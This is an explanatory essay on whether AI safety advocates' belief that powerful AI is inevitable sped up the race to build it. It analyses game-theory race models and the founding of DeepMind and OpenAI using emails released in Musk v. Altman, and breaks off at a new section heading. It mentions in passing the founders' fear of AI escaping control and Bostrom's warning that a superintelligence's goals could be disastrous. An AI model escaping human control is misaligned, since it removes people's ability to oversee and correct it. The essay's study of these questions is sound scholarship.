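# How AI safety advocates' belief that powerful AI is inevitable may have sped up the race to build it

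## The premise, the charge and how to test it

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, forums and institutes that has warned since the 2000s that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and could even cause human extinction. Its members disagree about strategy, but many have shared the belief that powerful AI will arrive whatever any one person, company or movement does (the inevitability premise). This belief can change how people respond to a technology they fear. They will probably try to stop it if they think it is avoidable, but if they think it is unavoidable, they are more likely to ask who should build it, and may settle on careful people, such as friends and colleagues.

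People in this network or on its edge helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all became frontier companies, meaning those that train the most capable AI models of their time. Critics say that these people helped to start a race, in which each developer or state moves faster than it would choose to for fear that another will get there first. Salon (2024) made this charge from outside the network against the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who worried that the race might end in extinction. Insiders make it too. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) quotes Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

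The race is usually to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and is far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of when either will arrive are called timelines, and they depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

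### Who belongs to the community

AI safety advocates have no formal membership list, but Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists the Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and OpenAI among the community's organisations, and Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy as key funders. Much of the early money and talent came through effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to do the most good.

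People who worry about AI and people who build it share social and professional circles, which outsiders find odd. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, asked readers to imagine oil executives and Greenpeace going to the same parties. Researchers in the field divide their work into capabilities (what AI systems can do) and safety, which includes alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In 2022 two of the biggest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI, which Alexander called the two biggest capabilities companies. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to his post, adds that the two groups are close partly because both want a technological utopia and regard AI as the best tool for building it.

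Three men are hard to classify as AI safety advocates. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, spoke prominently about the dangers of AI before and after he co-founded the company. Musk gave money to safety work but also co-founded OpenAI, a decision Alexander attributes to his habit of doing cool-sounding things on impulse and regretting them later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the United States must reach superintelligence first. A commenter on the forum post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* puts the word "safety" in quotation marks when describing Aschenbrenner's strategy.

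The definition of the AI safety community can settle whether the charge is true before anyone looks at evidence. If Altman and Musk count as members, the community founded OpenAI, but if they don't, it supplied arguments, staff and goodwill to a company that other people founded. It seems more useful to ask whether each person, member or not, feared advanced AI, thought it was unstoppable, and acted because of both.

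### Four claims inside one premise

"It's inevitable" is a compact phrase for at least four separate claims:

1. Someone will build AGI.
2. It will come soon.
3. Whoever gets there first will gain decisively.
4. If one developer abstains, another will take its place.

People often assert these claims together. Anyone who expects AGI soon must also expect someone to build it, but otherwise a person can accept any one of them and reject the rest.

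Someone who is certain that AGI will be built, but expects it around 2080, would see decades in which governments could agree on rules and would have little reason to hurry into the field. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power were in the 2030s, while some leaders of frontier companies expected AGI within one to four years. A near date was therefore a respectable view, but people could dispute it without doubting that AGI would come eventually.

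Even if powerful AI is near, it doesn't follow that building it first would bring a decisive prize. In its strong version, that prize is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the worry that a superintelligence might cancel an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines or building a leak-proof missile defence. The paper also covers doubters, including the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would defeat such schemes even against superintelligence, and others who expect spies to erase any lead. If the doubters are right, coming second in the race is tolerable.

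The last claim supports what ethicists call the replaceability argument, that doing a risky thing adds little harm because someone else would do it anyway. The argument doesn't require a belief in AGI. An engineer who thinks AGI is a fantasy may still expect another engineer to take the job she turns down. The argument can also fail for a technology that does eventually arrive. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, recalls that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928 and that nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. AI now has many investors waiting to fund it, which penicillin didn't, so the case is weak evidence about the present. It may be a better guide to 2010, when DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI and few others were trying.

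Replacement also takes time, which is easy to overlook when people call powerful AI inevitable. Alexander, defending the community's friendliness towards the companies, asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He said he had made up the dates, and that if the real gap were thirty years, the delay might allow a revolution in alignment. Grace suspects a wider habit of treating any pressure, however slight, as irresistible, so that people count a temporary delay as no delay at all.

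Together, the four claims make a strong case for building powerful AI. Without one of them, the case is weaker but may still hold. When Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 to propose what became OpenAI, he needed to believe only that someone would build AI and that someone other than Google should do it first.

A government doesn't have to be certain that a rival will build superintelligence either, and a modest change in how likely it thinks that is can reverse its own decision to build. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, imagine a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it refrains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers no better than losing control. A government that cares most about its own survival would build, because 10% is less than 20%. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%,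 the same reasoning would lead it to wait.

### How such beliefs could speed up a race

New companies are the most visible way this belief may have sped up the race. A founder who believes that someone will build AGI starts a company to do it carefully, which gives existing developers another competitor. Alexander thinks DeepMind's founders may have hoped to gather the talent in one safety-conscious place, where nobody would need to hurry. He says OpenAI's creation probably started a race against DeepMind. The forum post *AGI in sight our look at the game board* dates OpenAI's contribution later, to the language model GPT-3 and then ChatGPT, and calls the company a major kickstarter of the race despite its safety mission.

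Investors and employees can also speed up the race without anyone founding a new company. An investor who thinks AGI is coming anyway may buy a stake in the hope of influence, and a worried graduate may join a frontier company to be present when decisions are made. How much they speed it up depends on how scarce money and talent are. Investment helps a company a great deal when other investors consider it a fantasy, and very little when it is turning investors away.

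A third way safety advocates may have sped up the race is through technical work. Alignment researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that people rate higher. A model that does what people want is also a better product. Some in the community defended faster progress outright, which gave people who fear AI a reason to speed it up. One of their arguments was that unused potential, such as spare computing power, creates an "overhang" that could later allow a sudden jump in capabilities. If developers use the potential as it appears, progress may be smoother and easier to manage. Grace lists this argument among the reasons she heard for not trying to slow AI down.

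The last channel is government interest in AI. Political scientists use the word securitisation for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that extraordinary measures seem justified. Warnings that AI could end humanity and warnings that a rival could use it to rule the world both fit this description. According to Transformer, many early safety advocates preferred to work quietly because they feared that publicity would set off the race they wanted to avoid. But in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and it helped to motivate OpenAI's founding. A decade later a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. That recommendation alone does not prove that the commissioners took the idea from safety advocates, since Washington had its own reasons to compete with Beijing. Influence on states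 is also harder to trace than influence that shows up in a founding document or an investment.

### How a forecast can create the race it predicts

Forecasters sometimes bring about what they forecast. Gordon Moore's observation about how fast computer chips were improving became a plan for the chip industry, because each firm expected to fall behind if it didn't keep up with that pace. Moore himself called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of AGI can work the same way, by drawing in funding and talent. Their evidence is the analogy with chips, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is. A simple game-theory model can at least show when the effect could exist.

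Two developers each decide whether to hold back or race. The numbers are one developer's payoffs, and the other faces the same table.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 1 |

Each developer does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone. Let *q* be one developer's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 4*q*. Racing yields 3 if the rival holds back and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1 + 2*q*. Restraint has the higher expected payoff only if *q* is above one half.

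Suppose both developers start with *q* at 0.6. Restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 2.2, so both hold back. Then a respected forecaster announces that a race is coming, and each developer lowers *q* to 0.4. Restraint is now worth 1.6 and racing 1.8, so both race, and each gets 1 instead of 4. The technology has not changed, and neither developer has become greedier. Yet the forecaster looks prescient, because anyone who checks the prediction against events will find that it came true.

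If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. That is 1 more than the 4*q* from holding back, whatever *q* is, so each developer races even if it's sure that the other won't. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In it, a forecast that the rival will race or hold back doesn't change what a developer does, so it does neither harm nor good.

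The charge against the community depends partly on how much a developer stood to gain by racing while others held back. If the gains were modest, people who kept saying that others would race could have caused a race that nobody wanted. If the gains were huge, developers would have raced whatever anyone said about their rivals, and only something that changed the payoffs, such as an enforceable treaty, would have helped.

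Statements from the industry don't show which game it was. David Krueger, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, told Canadian parliamentarians that company heads want something to defuse the race but generally don't believe that's possible. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who feel unable to slow down safely on their own and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint. A developer in either game could say these things, because it needs reassurance about its rivals in the first and someone to force it to hold back in the second.

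A forecast can also change how large the players think the prize is. In the first table, with *q* at 0.6, suppose a persuasive essay raises the perceived payoff for racing alone from 3 to 3.5. Racing is now worth 2.5 against 2.4 for restraint, so the developer races, even though the essay contained nothing about its rival. If the perceived payoff rises to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. This possibility matters most for large players that had not been paying attention, such as a government or a rich technology company.

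Safety advocates have usually said both that AGI would be enormously powerful and that it might kill everyone. Someone who believes both claims may well hold back from building it, because the danger makes winning the race less valuable, but someone who accepts the power and discounts the danger will think winning is worth more than he did before.

### Published models of AI races

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence between states resembles the first game, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the main assumption of those who favor racing, that the winner gains a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes the race terrible for everyone in it. A state about to lose might attack first, and whoever controlled the winning system could overturn democracy at home. If joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, a joint race 1, racing alone 2 and holding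 back alone 0, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine. Even quite imperfect inspection could then be enough to keep both states from racing. The conclusion depends on these payoffs, and a government that dismissed the dangers would choose different ones.

An older model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), takes as given that several teams are racing to build the first AI and predicts how careful they will be. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The model also includes enmity, *e*, which runs from 0, where teams don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad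 as a disaster. Finally, *μ* measures how much skill counts relative to skimping on safety.

If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), where *e* is the enmity between teams and *n* is the number of teams, or zero if that figure would be negative. With *μ* at 1 and full enmity, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero. If the two fully hostile teams learn their own skill, or everyone's, the chance rises from 50% to 67%.

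In this model, a founder who adds a company to the field usually adds danger, and so does a writer who persuades each side that the other's victory would be a disaster. But one result partly favours the founders. When every team's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, and the larger its lead over the runner-up, the safer it is. A careful company could therefore stay careful if it got far ahead, but if it only caught up with the leader, it would shrink the lead and make the leader less safe.

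Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in 2025, reaches the bleakest result. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and the first to deploy wins a prize *V*. Otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe of size *D*. In the winner-takes-all case the leader expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The catastrophe term is the same for both, so leading beats following whenever *πV* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is. If *π* is one half, *I* is 1, *V* is 50 and *D* is 100, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower 50. Each player therefore prefers to go first, even though both would be better off if nobody deployed.

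This result depends on comparing −26 with −50. Both sides would get zero if nobody deployed, but Tan excludes that outcome by treating the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way, so the replaceability argument is one of the model's assumptions. Tan contrasts the model with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice before the race begins and find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. If both models are roughly right, what people believed about one another mattered most early on.

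A developer that trusts itself more than its rival has an extra motive to go first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". It equals *D* times the difference between the developer's own chance of safe deployment and the rival's. If *D* is still 100 and *I* is still 1, a developer that rates its own chance at 0.6 and its rival's at 0.5 has a premium of 10, enough to make it deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. A greater fear of catastrophe then makes the developer hurry more, provided that it believes, perhaps sincerely but mistakenly, that the rival will go ahead regardless and that its own safety work is better.

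### Four questions for each case

The models show that the charge could be true. Whether it is true of DeepMind, ChatGPT or American policy towards China depends on what people did, and the same four questions apply to each case.

*What did they believe?* Emails and essays from the time are better evidence than later recollections, because founders have reason to remember their motives as better than they were, and critics have reason to remember them as worse. It also matters which of the four claims a person held. Someone who thought AGI was certain but distant had a different reason to act from someone who thought Google was five years from building it.

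The belief that powerful AI is inevitable explains a decision only if the person would probably have decided otherwise without it. People also build AI for money or because they enjoy the problem, and Grace mentions others who hope it will arrive in time to save their own lives. Anyone who wants the utopia that AI Impacts describes might build AI even if they thought it was avoidable.

A race in the strict sense means that others moved faster than they would otherwise have chosen to, which fast progress alone doesn't show. Better evidence would be a rival bringing forward a launch or dropping a safety test and giving competition as its reason. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses an even stricter definition, under which an actor is racing only if its decisions about frontier AI stem mainly from the goal of reaching AGI before others.

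*What would have happened otherwise?* This counterfactual question is the hardest of the four because nobody can observe the answer. The best available evidence is usually about who else was working on the same thing, how much money they had, and how many months or years behind they were.

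## The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, 2010 to 2019

In 2010 hardly anyone would fund AGI research, so a little help could matter a lot. That year Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and games programmer with a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and already feared it.

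In 2011, while he was helping to build AGI, Legg told an interviewer on LessWrong, a forum popular in the AI safety community, that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. When asked how likely it was to end in human extinction, he answered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anyone had a good estimate.

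### How DeepMind found its first investor

Legg also knew where to look for money. According to *Book Review*, a Substack essay on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. There he introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who was among the first to warn that AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky introduced the pair to the investor Peter Thiel, who backed them. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, adds that Yudkowsky hosted the conference and Thiel paid for it.

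According to a LessWrong *Book review* of the same biography, part of DeepMind's appeal to Thiel in 2010 was that backing it went against conventional opinion, but by late 2012 he would put in no more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk were also early investors. In 2014 the founders sold DeepMind to Google for $400 million or more, according to press reports. Hassabis was unenthusiastic about joining Google, but he disliked spending his time on fundraising.

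The inevitability premise doesn't explain Hassabis's part in this very well. The Council on Foreign Relations' page on Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* presents him as a man of great scientific curiosity who turned down a seven-figure offer before he was 18. He wanted AI as a tool for understanding the universe, and he would probably have tried to build it even if he had thought humanity could do without it. Legg is harder to judge, because he had the same scientific interest but also made forecasts about AI and feared it.

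The community's clearest contribution was introducing Hassabis to Thiel when money for AGI was scarce. But Thiel was already interested enough in the subject to pay for a conference on it, so Hassabis might have reached him some other way. And if AGI looked mainstream to Thiel by late 2012, other investors were presumably becoming interested too. If DeepMind had failed to raise money in 2010, it might have succeeded two or three years later, provided its founders had stayed together.

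Thiel has since turned against Yudkowsky. Gizmodo reported that in a private lecture he described a modern Antichrist as "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

### Altman's email of 25 May 2015

Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed the people who went on to found OpenAI. Their reasoning is unusually well documented because Musk sued Sam Altman and OpenAI in 2024, and the court released many of their emails. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a LessWrong compilation, combines these with messages that OpenAI published in its own defence. Both sides chose documents that would help them win, and one commenter on the compilation warns that powerful people have their frankest conversations by phone. Still, the emails were written before Musk and Altman became opponents in court.

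In May 2015 Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), which invests in early-stage start-ups. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a message he sent to Musk on 25 May. He began by saying that he had been thinking a lot about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not".

Altman considered only whether anyone could stop AI permanently, and offered no view on delaying it. He gave no date for its arrival, and his argument didn't depend on one.

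If AI was going to happen anyway, Altman continued, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He didn't explain what was wrong with Google, perhaps because he knew that Musk agreed. More importantly, he treated the new project as a replacement for Google at the front of the field. He didn't consider that Google might respond to a competitor by speeding up, which would make AI arrive sooner.

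Altman then asked whether YC should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The Manhattan Project was the American programme to build the atomic bomb, which began amid fears that Germany would build one first. Altman thought he could recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, staff would earn start-up-style rewards if the project worked, and the project would comply with and "aggressively support" all regulation. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation."

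A month later Altman sent a fuller plan, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The mission was now to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he said seemed the safest version of the future. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". Five people would govern the technology and decide what was good for the world when this wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

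The two men had also discussed a public letter calling for regulation. Altman suggested waiting until the lab was running to release it, with a message about the constraints the world needed. He expected more people to support it after that. The tactic was reasonable for someone who wanted to be taken seriously, but it put building AI ahead of asking governments to restrain it.

### What the founders took from *Superintelligence*

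Musk and Altman had both read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman recommended it in a February 2015 blog post and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* says that each of them met Bostrom at least once that year.

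Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that unless its makers solved some very hard problems, its goals would probably be disastrous for people. Readers could conclude either that nobody should hurry or that the right people should build it first. Bostrom warned against races and favoured collaboration. He had co-written the 2013 model described earlier, in which adding hostile teams to a race makes disaster more likely.

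The danger OpenAI's founders raised most often in their emails was that one person or company would control AGI, though they also worried about machines escaping control. In April 2016, a journalist asked Musk to respond to Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's fears "hysterical". Musk wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and that no single company or person should control it, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI."

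Ordinary concern about Google's monopoly power would hardly have led Musk to promise a new nonprofit as much as a billion dollars. He had to believe that whoever built powerful AI first might gain far more than a market, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the best-known argument for that belief.

### Musk's fear of Hassabis and the bidding for researchers

Musk thought DeepMind was the likely winner. In February 2016 he told his colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought the chance that DeepMind would build what he called "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field still lacked key ideas. Musk preferred to overestimate competitors, and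 he wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency".

This fear had affected OpenAI's plans before it launched. In November 2015 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, drafted an announcement with a funding figure of $100 million. Musk proposed a commitment of $1 billion instead, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. OpenAI announced the $1 billion that December. Musk contributed $38 million over the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

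On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind planned to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill the new lab. He proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The next day OpenAI raised the salary of each founding team member from $175,000 to $275,000. Altman also told Musk that the staff felt great, and that DeepMind unfortunately lacked "do the right thing" as a selling point.

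By Brockman's account, OpenAI wanted to hire one researcher whom Facebook was paying $800,000 a year and another whom Google was paying $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. OpenAI offered recruits a $175,000 salary and a $125,000 bonus. Some researchers accepted the lower pay because they believed in the mission. Concern about safety and concentrated power therefore helped OpenAI draw scarce talent away from richer companies, whatever the founders' private motives were.

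The episode is the earliest documented competition between the two labs, but it is weak evidence of a race in the strict sense. Altman said DeepMind responded by offering people more money. He didn't claim that DeepMind had brought a project forward or cut back its safety work. Urgency is easier to see at OpenAI, where Musk asked for a significant result within six to nine months so that talented researchers would "sit up and take notice".

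### Scott Alexander's objection

Some people in the AI safety community welcomed the new lab. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, presented OpenAI as good news in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Scott Alexander was worried, and six days after the launch he published "Should AI Be Open?", which objected to OpenAI's plan to share its research with everyone.

Alexander argued that openness would be dangerous if an AI could improve very suddenly once it reached a certain level (a "hard takeoff") and if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one. Careful developers would need time, but if everyone had the same designs, the most careless developer could go ahead at once and set the pace. He accepted that sharing might be a good defence against a monopolist if progress was slow and AI was easy to control.

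In January 2016 a correspondent whose name the court redacted sent Musk the post and warned him that OpenAI's approach might make the world more dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within the hour without disputing the scenario. He wrote that as AI came closer, it would "make sense to start being less open". The "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, he explained, and it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

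Brockman offered another defence that March, in answers he drafted for *Wired*. He argued that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This works only if no AI can quickly pull far ahead of the others, and Alexander had begun his objection by supposing that one could.

Sutskever's reply addressed the problem of publishing, which a lab can stop doing, but not the effect of the lab's existence. For its first few years, OpenAI also helped the rival it feared. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk, apparently with some pride, that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated figures to run and jump. Six months later Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, told Musk that a lab that couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing might be "making things worse" by giving Google its advances for free.

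### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

The community's institutions gave OpenAI their most direct support in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI could spend the money as it liked. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, took charge of overseeing its work on safety and governance. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, classed the grant as work on the risks of advanced AI but acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art.

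Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to become important, and it expected the main benefit of its funding to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to the foundation and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

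The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman criticised the deal in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He reasoned that if $30 million meant little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, probably Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as an AI safety organisation.

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant looks small next to the billion dollars pledged to OpenAI, but it was large compared with the $38 million Musk actually gave. Its relative size weakens Hoffman's reason for thinking that OpenAI wanted legitimacy, but strengthens the more basic complaint that safety money paid for capabilities. The grant came fifteen months after the launch, so it can't explain why OpenAI was founded. Altman reportedly treated it as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy was free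 to decline.

Karnofsky's board seat didn't keep OpenAI a pure nonprofit. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit company, Altman told Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis that the idea had irked Karnofsky, who might give much more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million. The founders dropped the plan that month, mainly because they had quarrelled over who would control the company. In March 2019, while Karnofsky was on the board, OpenAI created a for-profit arm anyway. He may have improved its terms or encouraged safety work in ways that left no public record.

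### From nonprofit to capped profit

The founders changed their minds about the nonprofit because of the price of computing power. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year, expand from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000 chips. He thought computers might be powerful enough for AGI in as little as four years, and that researchers would find the right algorithm within another two to four years. Altman's argument in his first email did not depend on a timeline, but a short timeline was now part of the case for raising money.

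Negotiations over a for-profit company broke down in September 2017. Musk had wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. In a joint email, Sutskever and Brockman objected that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one, and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and admitted that they had let the prospect of money influence them. Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

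By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". In a reply that month, Brockman wrote that OpenAI should put more effort into safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted the company to be willing to lose, an outlook he described as "better red than dead", after the Cold War slogan of people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war.

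Brockman made this point under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called the company's biggest tool. In the same email he proposed custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff that would grow from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He also believed that OpenAI alone was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. He may well have meant all of it. His confidence gave OpenAI an extra motive to go first, which Tan calls a saviour premium.

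In April 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that committed OpenAI to act on Brockman's outlook. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Musk, who had resigned from the board in February, replied that the draft sounded fine.

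Few companies promise to help a competitor win. In the trust dilemma described earlier, such a promise could be valuable, since a developer that expects its rival to stop has less reason to race. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it was to AGI. The leading rival in 2018 was DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders, who had privately compared its chief executive to a dictator, seem unlikely to have decided that he qualified. The promise also applied only when a rival was close to AGI. Until then, the Charter committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of capabilities, on the grounds that safety and policy work alone would not give it enough influence.

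Keeping up soon cost more than donors would give. In December 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Three months later Altman sent him the announcement of a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, whose first investors could earn at most 100 times their money. In the announcement, OpenAI repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a competitive race. By then it had also released GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT. Altman was already discussing a further investment of several billion dollars, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019.

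### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued over this change of structure, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which The Ringer (2026) reported have time limits of two and three years.

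On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, the jury took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The nine jurors' verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026). Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

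The outcome is therefore not evidence either way on whether the founders betrayed their mission. OpenAI's defence is more useful. According to The Decoder, its lawyers argued that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind. Lawyers choose arguments that help their clients, but this one matches what the founders told one another in 2017 and 2018. OpenAI's stated reason for taking investors' money was thus competition with Google, although the lab had begun as a safeguard against Google.

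### How far safety beliefs explain the two foundings

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few respectable people took the subject seriously, and played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a critic who wanted OpenAI to stop, and he had an interest in suggesting that Yudkowsky shared responsibility for accelerating AGI.

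Other sources support what he said about DeepMind's funding. The claim about OpenAI is harder to check. Neither Altman nor Musk mentions Yudkowsky in their published emails from 2015, but both had read Bostrom, who drew heavily on Yudkowsky's ideas. The Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, a review of Keach Hagey's Altman biography *The Optimist*, also describes Thiel as a mentor to both Altman and Yudkowsky. "More than anyone else" is surely an exaggeration, given how much the field owes to the people who made neural networks work.

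Safety beliefs explain the founding of OpenAI better than that of DeepMind. Hassabis had scientific reasons for starting DeepMind and needed an investor. OpenAI's founders needed a reason to start another lab when Google and Facebook already employed many of the best researchers, and Altman gave them one by arguing that someone would build AI anyway. His argument appealed to Musk's fear of Hassabis and gave researchers a reason to turn down higher-paying jobs.

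Rivalry and ambition were also motives, and they are hard to separate from the fear. Musk may have sincerely feared an AGI dictatorship while also wanting to be in charge, since people who fear that someone else will misuse power often conclude that they should hold it themselves. Altman's motives puzzled even his co-founders. But without the belief that AI was unstoppable and enormously dangerous in the wrong hands, Musk would probably not have funded a nonprofit, and OpenAI would probably not have existed in the form it took in December 2015.

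Some competition would have existed even without the safety advocates' beliefs. Facebook competed with Google for talent although its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, dismissed fears of AI as far-fetched. It was paying researchers up to $800,000 a year and, by Sutskever's estimate, had between 15,000 and 20,000 graphics chips in 2017. But Facebook had not been founded to build the first general AI, and in 2015 most of the people willing to organise a new lab around that goal had read about how it might go wrong.

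## Alignment research that helped produce ChatGPT

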